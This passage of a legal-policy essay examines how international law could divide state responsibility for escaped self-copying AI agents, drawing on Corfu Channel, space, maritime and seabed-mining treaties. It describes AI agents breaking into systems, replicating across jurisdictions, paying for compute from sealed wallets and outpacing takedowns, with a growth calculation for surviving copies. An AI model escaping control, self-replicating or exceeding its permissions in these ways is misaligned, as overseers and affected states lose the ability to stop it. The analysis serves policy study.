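| United States (home state) | Authority over OpenAI and its testing | No sign that officials knew in June; reason to ask questions after 21 July | Could set rules for internal tests and require prompt warnings |
| Actual host state (location unpublished) | Territory | Unknown | Same as the United States if the servers were there |
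| Australia (injured state) | Owner of the portal | None before the email of 10 September | Could close the portal and repair the flaw |
| Belmark (if it had hosted the servers) | Territory | Probably none until someone told it | Could preserve and share records; too late to stop the run |
| Corvia (if a copy had survived there) | Territory | None until a warning or a trace | Could disconnect the copy |

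Responsibility for the nightly thefts would also be easier to divide among the states than for the crane accident, because a tribunal could look at each night separately. Corvia would not be responsible for data that the copy took before Corvia knew or should have known about it. For those nights, Australia could complain only about the United States, and its case would be stronger for thefts after 12 August, when a reporting rule would have produced a warning. If Corvia then received a precise warning and left the machines connected, Australia could hold both governments responsible for what the copy took from then on.

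## What happens when copies move to a state that cannot or will not act?

Corvia might receive a precise warning from Dunmar and still leave the copy running. It would then be a permissive state, one that lacks the law, the means or the will to stop harmful systems on its territory. Which of these it lacks matters a great deal to Dunmar, because some of these failures are breaches that are hard to punish and others are not breaches.

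### No law to use

In May 2000 a computer worm spread around the world from Manila. It arrived as an email with the subject "I LOVE YOU". Opening the attachment damaged files and sent the same email to everyone in the victim's address book. *Country Report on Cybercrime*, which Sosa wrote when he headed a Philippine police unit for transnational crime, puts the damage at 5.5 billion dollars and mentions reports of 10 billion.

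Investigators found a suspect, the former student Onel de Guzman, within a week. He admitted that he might have released the worm by accident but would not say whether he had written it, according to CBS News. In August the Philippine justice department dropped the case because the charges either did not cover hacking or lacked evidence. President Joseph Estrada had signed a law against hacking and viruses on 14 June, but it could not apply to the worm's release in May. *Philippines / Cyber Law* (Cutler, 2000) reported that the bill had been before the Philippine Congress for four years.

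The Philippines did nothing wrong by refusing to convict de Guzman under a law that did not yet exist, since human rights law forbids retroactive punishment. A foreign government could only have complained that the law came too late. Since the *Alabama* arbitration, gaps in a state's own statutes have been no excuse, so the gap was in Philippine law, not international law. Even so, the complaint would have been weak in 2000, because due diligence depends on what a well-run government would have done at the time. The main treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, dates only from 2001. A government without a cybercrime law in 2026 is much harder to excuse.

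A criminal law would also do less for Corvia than it did for the Philippines, because nobody in Corvia released the copy. Corvia needs an official who can order a university to take its machines offline even when there is no suspect. It could create that power quickly. The Philippines enacted its stalled bill within six weeks of being embarrassed by the worm.

### Too little capacity

Enforcing the new Philippine law took much longer. The first conviction for hacking came in September 2005, when a man who had broken into the government's web portal pleaded guilty and got probation. By 2008 Sosa's unit had received 2,624 reports of computer crime, but the justice department counted just over 30 cases in the courts. The country's first emergency response team relied on unpaid volunteers and could rarely visit a victim. Most police officers had no proper training in digital evidence.

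In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) says the care international law expects of a state depends on the nature of the activity, the scientific knowledge of the time and the state's capabilities, so a state that is less able to act owes less. A state that has taken the expected care is not responsible for accidents or for the malicious acts of private persons. It must still notify the states that may suffer harm, but Chesterman thinks notice may be too little to avert a catastrophe.

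The law itself leaves this gap. If Corvia did everything a poor country could do and the copy still disabled the cranes, Corvia broke no rule and Dunmar has no claim against it. The alternative, holding poor states to a standard they cannot meet, would not remove any copies.

The excuse covers only what a state cannot do, however. Corvia may be unable to trace the copy's other victims or work out how it got in, but almost any government can call a university and have a machine disconnected. A state can also ask for help. In its 2016 articles on disasters, the International Law Commission proposed that a state has a duty to seek outside help when a disaster plainly exceeds its capacity, and may not arbitrarily refuse consent to that help. Those articles are not a treaty, and they deal with protecting people inside the affected state, but the idea fits this case well. If Arland offers to send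 engineers at its own expense and Corvia turns them away without a reason, Corvia can no longer use its lack of engineers as an excuse.

### A government that avoids finding out

A government can also escape the duty by deliberately staying uninformed. The Tallinn Manual rejects any duty to monitor networks, so a state that never monitors them may truthfully say it did not know.

The Corfu Channel judgment gives a partial answer. The International Court of Justice held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and that it cannot avoid doing so by saying it does not know the circumstances. It may also have to describe, "up to a certain point", how it used the means of information and inquiry it had. Dunmar could therefore ask Corvia which networks it had checked, when, and what it had found. If Corvia had an emergency team and never sent it to the university, that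 would count against it, much as Albania's failure to open an inquiry counted against Albania.

The answer would help Dunmar less if Corvia truthfully replied that it had no means of inquiry. The judges asked what a state did with the means it had and did not say which means it must acquire. The broader duty that Sayapin proposes would close this gap by requiring states to maintain institutions that can identify and reduce such risks before harm occurs. Under present law, the governments that reject general monitoring have left room for states to stay ignorant on purpose, although a direct warning removes most of that room.

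### Refusal, and the firms that shelter criminals

If Corvia knows about the copy, can disconnect it and decides not to, it is clearly in the same legal position as Albania, at least for governments that accept the Corfu Channel rule in cyberspace. Enforcing the rule is difficult because the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that loses may still not pay. Albania refused to pay the compensation the court set in December 1949, and did not settle the matter with the United Kingdom until the 1990s.

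Governments have faced this kind of refusal for years with "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals and ignore or evade police requests. On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers and two of its operators. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Zservers had supplied LockBit, a ransomware group that has extorted more than 120 million dollars. In *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks* (Bruce, 2025), the US State Department accused Russia of offering cybercriminals a safe harbour.

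The same three governments sanctioned a larger Russian host, Media Land, that November, though their lists differed. The United States named Media Land, three of its leaders and three related companies. Australia named two companies and two people, according to its government's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025). Britain's list also included Aeza Group, another host. The UK government warned in *UK smashes Russian cybercrime networks responsible for attacks on UK businesses* that Britain and its allies would go after these criminals if Russia would not.

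All these measures targeted companies and individuals, so none of the three governments had to prove that Russia had broken a duty of prevention. The sanctions are therefore poor evidence that these governments think such a duty exists, but better evidence of what states do when a territorial government refuses to help.

The results have been modest. An analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* expected Media Land to stay online until the network companies connecting it to the rest of the internet cut it off. One of those companies was British. Aeza, already under American sanctions, had regrouped with help from a company registered in Britain. In July 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Media Land, a sister company and three Russians, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information. The charges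 are unproved. According to the US Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, Media Land also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States.

A safe haven may shelter a hosting company's managers while many of its machines are in countries with working police forces. Those countries have an ordinary territorial duty to act on what is in their own data centres, whatever Russia does. A host that rented chips to stray AI copies would also need more expensive equipment and faster connections than one that sends spam, so it would depend more on foreign suppliers and sanctions should hurt it more. Sanctions would do little about a copy on a public university's computers in Corvia, because there is no criminal business to bankrupt.

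### Copies spread too thinly for any one state

Suppose the freight agent's copies run on 600 machines, a dozen in each of 50 countries. The Tallinn experts refused to add up small contributions from several countries, so perhaps no state has a duty under their rule, which would be another gap in the law itself.

Decentralised computing makes such a spread easier. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that run on networks which pay people in cryptocurrency to contribute their computers. Anyone can buy time on these networks without applying to a company. The agent runs inside a sealed area of the chip that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. It keeps the keys to its cryptocurrency wallet there, so it can pay its bills and nobody else can spend its money. An early example, the chatbot Truth Terminal, ran a social media account and a wallet in 2024, and its holdings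 came to be worth more than a million dollars on paper.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes this computing power as available without "a jurisdiction consenting". No state has to consent to the purchase, but every computer in the network is in some state's territory. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) goes further, claiming that none of the companies, networks and investors involved can stop such an agent. This is wrong for a single machine, because its owner can switch it off even without being able to read what is on it. The claim is closer to the truth for the agent as a whole, which can start again on another machine.

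Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can survive this way only if it starts new working copies faster than others take them down. A simple calculation shows why permissive states matter. Suppose one in ten suitable machines is in a permissive state, each copy starts one more each week on a machine chosen at random, and all other governments remove every copy on their territory before it can spread. A hundred copies in permissive states would start a hundred more in a week, of which ten would land in permissive states and survive. The total would grow from 100 to 110, and at that rate it would double in a little over seven weeks. If no state were permissive, the same removals would eliminate all the copies in a week.

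Real copies would grow more slowly, because they need money. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sustaining agent, and found that most partly self-sustaining ones relied on a single source of income, usually selling novelty cryptocurrencies. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay written after the break-in at Hugging Face, treats the cost of computing as the main natural limit on the spread of such agents, but suggests that today's best systems may already have the abilities they need.

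Governments can also act through payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that they have mostly regulated cryptocurrency at the exchanges where people swap it for ordinary money. An agent that pays for computing directly in cryptocurrency never has to use an exchange, but the people who rent out their computers probably will. But the survey treats how to reliably find and shut down such agents as an open research question.

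Chesterman proposes an international rule that the conduct of AI systems must remain traceable to someone with a presence in at least one state. Other states would then have at least one government to complain to about any system. The rule would help with companies that want to operate lawfully, but it would do nothing about a copy stripped of its identifying marks or an agent its makers had released anonymously.

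### Why other states may not simply reach in

Dunmar's own experts might be able to break into the university's computers and delete the copy within an hour. The obvious objection comes from the Corfu Channel case, which also gives Dunmar its best claim. After the explosions in the channel, Britain announced that it would sweep the strait for mines. Albania refused to allow this in its territorial waters and proposed a joint commission to decide which waters the sweep should cover. Britain swept the strait anyway on 12 and 13 November 1946, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by.

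Britain argued that it had acted in self-help and had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The court rejected both arguments. It saw the supposed right to intervene as "the manifestation of a policy of force", which by its nature only the most powerful states could use. It considered Albania's complete failure to do its duty after the explosions an extenuating circumstance but not a justification. The judges held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

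Britain's penalty was light, because the court considered its own declaration sufficient satisfaction for Albania. The court also relied on what the minesweepers had found to hold Albania responsible. Dunmar might calculate that an unlawful look at the university's logs would lead to a reprimand but win it the case. This weakens the judgment as a deterrent, though Corvia could do more than complain if it caught Dunmar's agents inside its networks.

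Police forces have since removed malicious software from foreign computers. In 2019 French police took over a server that controlled the Retadup worm and used it to make the worm delete itself from about 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. In 2023 the FBI redirected the traffic of Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers around the world, and sent those computers a program that uninstalled the malware. The US Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* reports that American prosecutors later charged a man in Moscow with leading the group behind Qakbot.

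Few governments seem to have objected to these operations. The others may accept such removals as lawful, or they may only have been glad to be rid of the malware or never noticed. Britain, which lost the argument about the mines, now even doubts that there is a separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace.

The minesweeping is a closer comparison for removing an AI copy than either of these operations, particularly if Corvia had refused. The programs in both operations took instructions from a server, as did the malware on Germany's picture frames, but Dunmar would have to break into each machine that held a copy. Doing so might also damage the university's research or interrupt Corvia's own investigation.

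Dunmar has two narrow legal arguments for acting without Corvia's consent. If Corvia has breached its duty, Dunmar may take countermeasures, which could include disabling the copy remotely. Dunmar must normally demand that Corvia comply first, its response must be proportionate, and it may not use force. If Corvia has done its best, it has not breached its duty, and Dunmar would have to plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way of averting it. The law therefore gives Dunmar less room to act against a weak state than against an obstructive one. This matters less in practice because a weak state is more likely to agree to help.

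Some governments go further and claim that a victim may use force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack from there. The United States relied on this claim in 2014 when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Other governments reject the doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it. Even the doctrine's supporters rely on the right of self-defence, which requires an armed attack. A crane accident caused by a program trying to move cargo is very unlikely to count as one. The British government's 2025 warning about Russia slightly resembled this doctrine, but the measures it announced were sanctions on companies and individuals.

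### Does the duty return to the home state?

If Corvia will not act and Dunmar is not allowed to, Dunmar will turn to Arland again. Arland's duty never ended, and Dunmar can argue that Corvia's failure increases what Arland must do.

The argument is strong for the period before release. It is well known that some governments shelter hackers and that others have no one to respond to requests for help. A properly informed observer would expect some copies of a self-copying agent to reach such places. Arland should therefore judge the risk of a release by what would happen in the least helpful country the copies might reach, rather than assume that someone competent would catch them.

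After the escape, Arland can still offer Corvia help and information, and it may have more power to act than it admits. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies share a wallet with their developer or pay it part of what they earn. They expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents because the arrangements are profitable. If the freight company was receiving such payments, Arland could order it to stop taking them. If the company also shared a wallet with the copies, Arland could order it to withdraw the money that kept them running.

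The argument against going further is that Arland cannot enter the university either. If Arland were responsible for every copy that Corvia chose to leave running, it would be insuring Dunmar against Corvia's decisions, and Corvia would have less reason to act. Such a duty would no longer be due diligence, because Arland could make every reasonable effort and still breach it. Creating the duty would require a treaty, and the governments with the most AI developers would have the most to lose by signing.

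Dunmar might instead turn to any state able to influence Corvia. The sanctions on Media Land show that outsiders have real influence through banks, suppliers and network connections. But the capacity-to-influence test comes from the Genocide Convention and does not extend to ordinary software accidents. It would also leave a rich country unsure how much pressure it had to apply, and give it an excuse to apply as much as it liked. Dunmar does not need the test for much of the problem, because states can act on their own territory. Britain can regulate a British network company, and Finland can inspect a server in Finland. The test would add a duty only for states whose connection with the copy is purely political or financial, where its legal basis is weakest.

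### Do developers look for permissive states?

This matters more if people deliberately place dangerous systems where no one will stop them, as criminals plainly do. American prosecutors allege that Media Land's owner advertised on criminal forums, and companies like it exist because some customers will pay to be out of reach of the police. Yet Media Land's machines in Finland and the United States suggest that even these customers value good network connections and want protection mainly for the people who run the business.

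There is little evidence that ordinary AI developers move abroad to escape safety rules, and no major developer is known to have done so. They do have a motive, since testing and licensing take time and money. Chesterman expects the industry to split into regulated and unregulated parts, and notes that American restrictions on stem cell research in 2001 drove research abroad. But a stem cell laboratory is easier to move than a company that needs thousands of advanced chips, a large electricity supply and engineers willing to relocate. Smaller operators, who only run a model that somebody else has published, could move much more easily.

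Builders of decentralised agents have a different aim. They want to escape control by any government or company, so they have little reason to prefer a particular country. Those whom Hu and colleagues interviewed spoke of resisting censorship, protecting privacy and sharing ownership with a community. *On the Loose* reports private conversations with several people, some of them wealthy, who intend to go further and release self-sustaining agents on purpose, as performance art or because they believe software can't be dangerous. This is one writer's account, but only one of those people would need to succeed for a self-sustaining agent to be at large.

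There is even less evidence that the agents themselves seek out permissive states. Hyperdimensional points out that in the Hugging Face break-in, the agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. A capable agent trying to finish a long task might learn that its copies last longer in some countries than in others, but nobody has reported this happening.

If a developer did move, the home state's duty would not help Dunmar, because the new home state would be permissive. International judges have worried about the same evasion in deep-sea mining, where companies might look for "sponsoring States of convenience". Registering elsewhere should not be enough for such evasion as long as the managers who approve releases stay in Arland.

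## How do other treaties pick the responsible state, and would that work for AI?

Shipowners were registering abroad to escape strict governments long before AI existed. The treaties on ships, satellites and seabed mining all link an operation to at least one state before it begins, and the link lasts wherever the ship sails or the satellite falls. A similar treaty for AI would link Arland to the freight agent on the day of its release, so Dunmar would not have to prove the link after a copy turned up in Corvia.

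The high seas, outer space and the deep seabed belong to no state, however, so without such a tie to a state there might be no government in charge. But a copy of an AI model always runs on a computer in some state's territory. A tie fixed when the model is released could give Dunmar another government to complain to, but it couldn't replace Corvia's duty to disconnect the university's machines.

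### Ships and their flags

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship sails under one state's flag, and on the high seas that state generally has exclusive jurisdiction over it. The flag state must keep a register of its ships, have qualified surveyors inspect them, make sure their crews are competent, and inquire into serious accidents, even though many of the ships never visit the country.

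The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state but doesn't define it. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it need not recognise the flag because there was no genuine link. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ruled that the requirement exists to make flag states supervise their ships better and does not let other states challenge a registration. A 1986 treaty meant to strengthen the link has never entered into force.

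Shipowners can therefore choose a flag of convenience by registering a ship in a state they have little other connection to. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, most of it for foreign owners. Some of these registries have good safety records, but an owner who dislikes one registry's inspections can move the ship to another.

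Port inspections are a backstop for when flag states fail to keep their ships safe. In March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships in their ports, share the results and detain unsafe vessels. Inspectors look at the ship's condition and papers, so whether it has a genuine link with its flag state hardly matters. The system works because a cargo ship must eventually enter a port, and neighbouring ports run the same checks.

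The closest AI equivalent of a port is a large data centre. Belmark could forbid its cloud companies to run any agent that lacks a safety certificate from its developer's home state. If the few dozen countries with AI cloud regions did the same, a company would gain little by going elsewhere. This would work quite well for the freight company, which needs to rent chips openly, but it would not affect the copy on the university's computers.

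The flag itself is a poor model for AI because the shipowner chooses it. A developer that could choose its responsible state would have reason to pick the one that requires the fewest tests, and it wouldn't have to move its engineers there.

### Satellites and launching states

Space law gives the operator less choice. Under article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, 2002), states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Many lawyers read this to mean that a state is responsible for a company's conduct in space as if it were the state's own. An equivalent rule for AI would have made the United States responsible for OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal, regardless of what American officials knew.

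The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the "launching State" liable for damage caused by a space object. A state qualifies if it launches the object, procures the launch, or if someone launches the object from its territory or facility. If several states launch an object jointly, the victim may claim the whole loss from any of them, and the one that pays may recover from the others. The victim must prove fault for damage to another state's satellite in space, but not for damage on the ground, where liability is absolute.

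If releasing an AI model counted as a launch, Arland would be a launching state because the release took place on its territory. Belmark might be another, since the copy left from a data centre there. Dunmar could claim full compensation from either without showing what a careful government would have done. Corvia would not be a launching state. That seems fair for the night the copy arrived, but too lenient if Corvia then ignored a warning.

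### What Canada recovered for Cosmos 954

States have hardly tested these rules. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* lists only one claim, over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor. The satellite broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally so. The search and clean-up lasted until October.

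| Operation | Total cost (Canadian dollars) | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Both periods | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

*After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed on 2 April 1981 to pay three million dollars, just under half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge liability.

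This is still a better result than Dunmar could expect under the ordinary duty of prevention, because Canada never had to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. But absolute liability did not make the Soviet Union more open. The Soviet Union did not warn Canada that the satellite was about to come down, and did not fully answer the first questions about the reactor for months. A treaty for AI would therefore need a separate duty to warn.

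Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for very dangerous activities. The settlement does not confirm this, so Dunmar could not rely on the argument without a treaty of its own. Even then, what Dunmar could claim for would depend on how the treaty defined damage. The Liability Convention covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property. An AI treaty that copied this definition would cover the two dockworkers but perhaps not the trade the port lost while it was shut.

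Canada had little trouble showing whose satellite it was. The Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations, one fragment bore Cyrillic letters, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was Soviet. A stray copy of an AI model may carry no mark showing where it came from.

When governments accepted absolute liability for satellites in 1972, they also knew how many objects each launch put into orbit, and they ran most launches themselves. A published AI model can be copied any number of times, and a state that accepted the same liability for it would have to pay for harm from every copy anyone ever ran. Governments might therefore accept such liability only for a narrow class of very dangerous models.

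The Rescue Agreement of 1968 has a less famous rule that fits Corvia's position better. A state that finds a foreign space object on its territory and has reason to think it hazardous may notify the launching authority. That authority must then immediately take effective steps to remove the danger, "under the direction and control" of the state that found the object. If an AI treaty had this rule, Corvia could require Arland to send engineers and could supervise everything they did on the university's network. Arland could no longer excuse itself by saying that it had no right to enter.

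### Sponsors of mining on the deep seabed

A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that the company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or that state's nationals effectively control it, from that other state too. Either state may refuse. The drafters did not think nationality and control were enough to make a company obey the rules, so they also required a deliberate decision to sponsor it.

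For AI, a sponsorship rule has a clear advantage over a ship's flag. Suppose again that the freight company has a letterbox in Arland while its managers and engineers work in Elmora. The company would need both governments' approval before releasing the agent, so the governments could not later argue about which of them had been in charge.

The judges also said that a sponsoring state needs laws, regulations and a way to enforce them, and that a private agreement with the company is not enough. These measures must remain in force as long as the mining contract and keep up with current standards. They must also cover obligations that continue after exploration ends. An AI sponsor's measures would similarly have to cover what the company owes after a release, such as reporting theft of the weights.

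A sponsor is liable only for its own failure to exercise due diligence, and the victim must prove that this failure caused the damage. If there are several sponsors, each may have to pay in full, unless the Authority's regulations provide otherwise. If a sponsor took all the appropriate measures and the company cannot pay, the victim may receive nothing. The judges rejected some governments' argument that the sponsor should cover the remaining loss, and suggested a trust fund instead. Dunmar would do worse under this system than under the Liability Convention, but governments would be much more likely to accept it.

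French (2011), in *From the Depths*, sees the opinion as more widely relevant to environmental and general international law. That is reasonable for the opinion's account of due diligence. But the requirement of a sponsor exists only because a treaty created it, so no court could extend it to AI developers by analogy.

The judges were also asked, in effect, to go easier on developing countries. They held that the general duties of sponsors apply equally to all, because companies from rich countries might otherwise set up in poor ones to get lighter rules. They warned that the spread of sponsors "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest environmental standards. But they allowed that the precautions a state must take may depend on the science and technology available to it.

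Later practice suggests that the warning was justified and that equal duties on paper do not remove the problem. By 2025 the small Pacific state of Nauru was sponsoring a mining company that belonged to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, and Canada was not a sponsor. In April 2025 the firm's American subsidiary applied for a mining permit under American law, outside the Authority's system. The United States could consider the application because it has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. A sponsorship treaty for AI would have the same weakness on a larger scale if the United States or China stayed out.

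### What could serve as registration for an AI model?

Some governments already keep lists of AI systems. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their services with regulators, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission. These lists help regulators supervise a market, but neither determines which state is responsible to another state for a copy of a system running abroad.

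The Registration Convention of 1975 shows what an international register might contain. For each space object, the state of registry gives the United Nations the names of the launching states, an identifying number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. An entry for the freight agent could name Arland and the company, describe the agent's purpose and usual tools, and give a 24-hour telephone number.

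The entry would also need a way to recognise a copy. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which is always the same for the same file. If the copy on the university's computers was exact and Corvia's technicians could read the file, they could calculate its hash, look it up and phone Arland within minutes. The public register could list the hash without revealing the weights.

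But changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so the hash can't identify a model that someone has compressed to fit a smaller computer or trained a little further. Investigators could then compare the weights themselves, since a lightly altered model usually still closely resembles the original. For a secret model, they would need the developer's help, because only the developer has the original. Under the Registration Convention, if a state cannot identify a space object that has damaged it or may be hazardous, other parties must help as far as feasible, especially those with tracking equipment. An AI treaty could put a similar duty on states with large AI laboratories.

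Deciding who is responsible for an altered model is harder. Guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025 treat a company as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if, roughly speaking, the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is sensible for deciding who must write the technical documents, but it would be a bad way to decide when a home state's responsibility ends or another state's begins. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that computation and can make the model much more dangerous.

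Space law illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to fix the responsible states once and never add another. When the Dutch company New Skies took over satellites that were already in orbit, the Netherlands maintained that it was not their launching state. For AI, it would be better if an alteration could add a responsible state without releasing the first one. If a firm in Elmora strips the safeguards from Arland's model, Elmora should answer for failing to supervise the firm, and Arland should still answer for permitting the model's release, judged by what it could have foreseen at the time. If many people have since made many alterations to the model, Arland may have been able to foresee very little of the resulting harm.

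Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two that share the same design. A merged model could have a home state for each of its parent models and another for the person who combined them. The Liability Convention covers a comparable case, where two states' space objects collide and damage a third state. The two states divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish each state's share. This rule could work for two parent models, but it would be unfair to make all ten home states liable for a merger of ten published models, especially if nine of the models were harmless.

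The register would not help investigators trace a distilled model to the original. A distilled model is trained only on another model's answers, so the two share no weights that investigators could compare. The state where the developer trained the new model would have to register it separately.

Many dangerous models would never appear on the register. Space law handles this well, because a state is liable for an object it launched even if it never registered the object. An AI treaty should follow the same rule, since otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by keeping no register. The law of the sea goes further and lets any state's warships board a ship without nationality on the high seas. Dunmar could not claim a similar right to delete an unregistered copy, because the copy is in Corvia. If nobody could find out who made it, Corvia would be the only state with a clear duty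 to act.

### What AI treaties and proposals do

The closest existing treaty, the Council of Europe's (2024) Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, does not allocate the duty to prevent cross-border harm among states. Under the convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, each party must cover AI activities of public authorities and of companies working for them. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", and can do so by applying the convention's principles or taking other appropriate measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty.

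The freight company is private, so Arland could join the convention and still decide for itself how to regulate the company. The article on scope does not distinguish between home, host and receiving states. It also leaves much of the period before release uncovered, because it excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

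National defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises both the unclear rules for companies and what it calls a blanket exemption for security. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because exempt activities are still expected to comply with international law. A larger problem for Dunmar is that the convention binds only its parties. If Corvia hasn't joined, it has no duty under the convention to remove a copy, although Arland, as a party, might have to address the risks of releasing one.

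*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different protection, in which developers build AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. States would agree on the text and deploy only agents designed to follow it. An agent's actions would count as those of the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The proposal binds the deploying state but leaves out private companies' agents, so it would not yet cover the freight agent or any of the agents that broke into real systems in 2026.

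The technique could nevertheless matter more than the rule on attribution. A legal duty on Arland has no force in a state that has not joined, but a restriction built into the model would be in every copy. An agent that refused to enter computers without permission would refuse in Corvia as well as in Arland. However, recent break-ins give reason to doubt that the restriction would work, and someone who has the weights could remove it by retraining the model.

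Other proposals focus on hardware. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Such a treaty would mainly bind the states where the chips are, so these host states would do most of the supervising. It could prevent a dangerous model from being trained, which no receiving state can do. It would be much less effective against copies of existing models, because running them takes far fewer chips than training. Parties could refuse to sell chips to states outside the treaty, but could not recover chips already there.

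*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) turns from prevention to compensation, where the closest model is the law on nuclear accidents. That law makes a reactor's operator alone liable, without proof of fault. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state adds at least €500 million, and the member states together provide at least €300 million more. Claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

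That last rule would be hard to apply to AI. The freight agent, for example, escaped in Belmark, ran in Corvia and did its damage in Dunmar. Tran also doubts that there is one obvious company to hold liable. A reactor has a large operator that can afford to insure it, but a small firm with almost no assets may adapt a foreign developer's AI model. Public money is also a problem, because taxpayers would cover the losses while developers kept the profits.

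Tran deliberately proposes no particular institution, so the paper would not bind any state as it stands. If governments built a fund on the nuclear model, the contributing states would have to pay into it, and its rules would determine whether it covered harm from copies elsewhere. The nuclear treaties show the risk of gaps in coverage. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna systems operated separately, so victims in a member state of one had no automatic claim over an accident in a member state of the other. The international scheme for Covid vaccine injuries is more encouraging, since it covered people in conflict zones and countries with weak courts without requiring proof of fault. A fund that paid according to where the victim was could compensate the dockworkers' families even if Corvia had never joined, but it would not switch off the copy.

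The newest proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

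The announcement does not say which state would have to ensure these aims are met, or whether the compact would be legally binding. Most of the aims concern developers, so the duties would probably fall on their home states. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact has a better chance of reaching the main developers than a treaty among European states would. But G20 agreements are normally political commitments, and a small country like Corvia would not take part in the negotiations. Britain is also postponing its own dedicated AI law until there is international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

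Two parts of the British plan could still help a state that never joins. Burnham offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which Corvia's emergency team could use to identify a copy. A duty to report incidents quickly would also help if it set a deadline and required developers to tell the affected state directly. Even Australia, a G20 member, waited weeks for OpenAI's email. Nothing published so far indicates how soon a developer would have to report under the compact, or whether it would have to warn a government outside the group.
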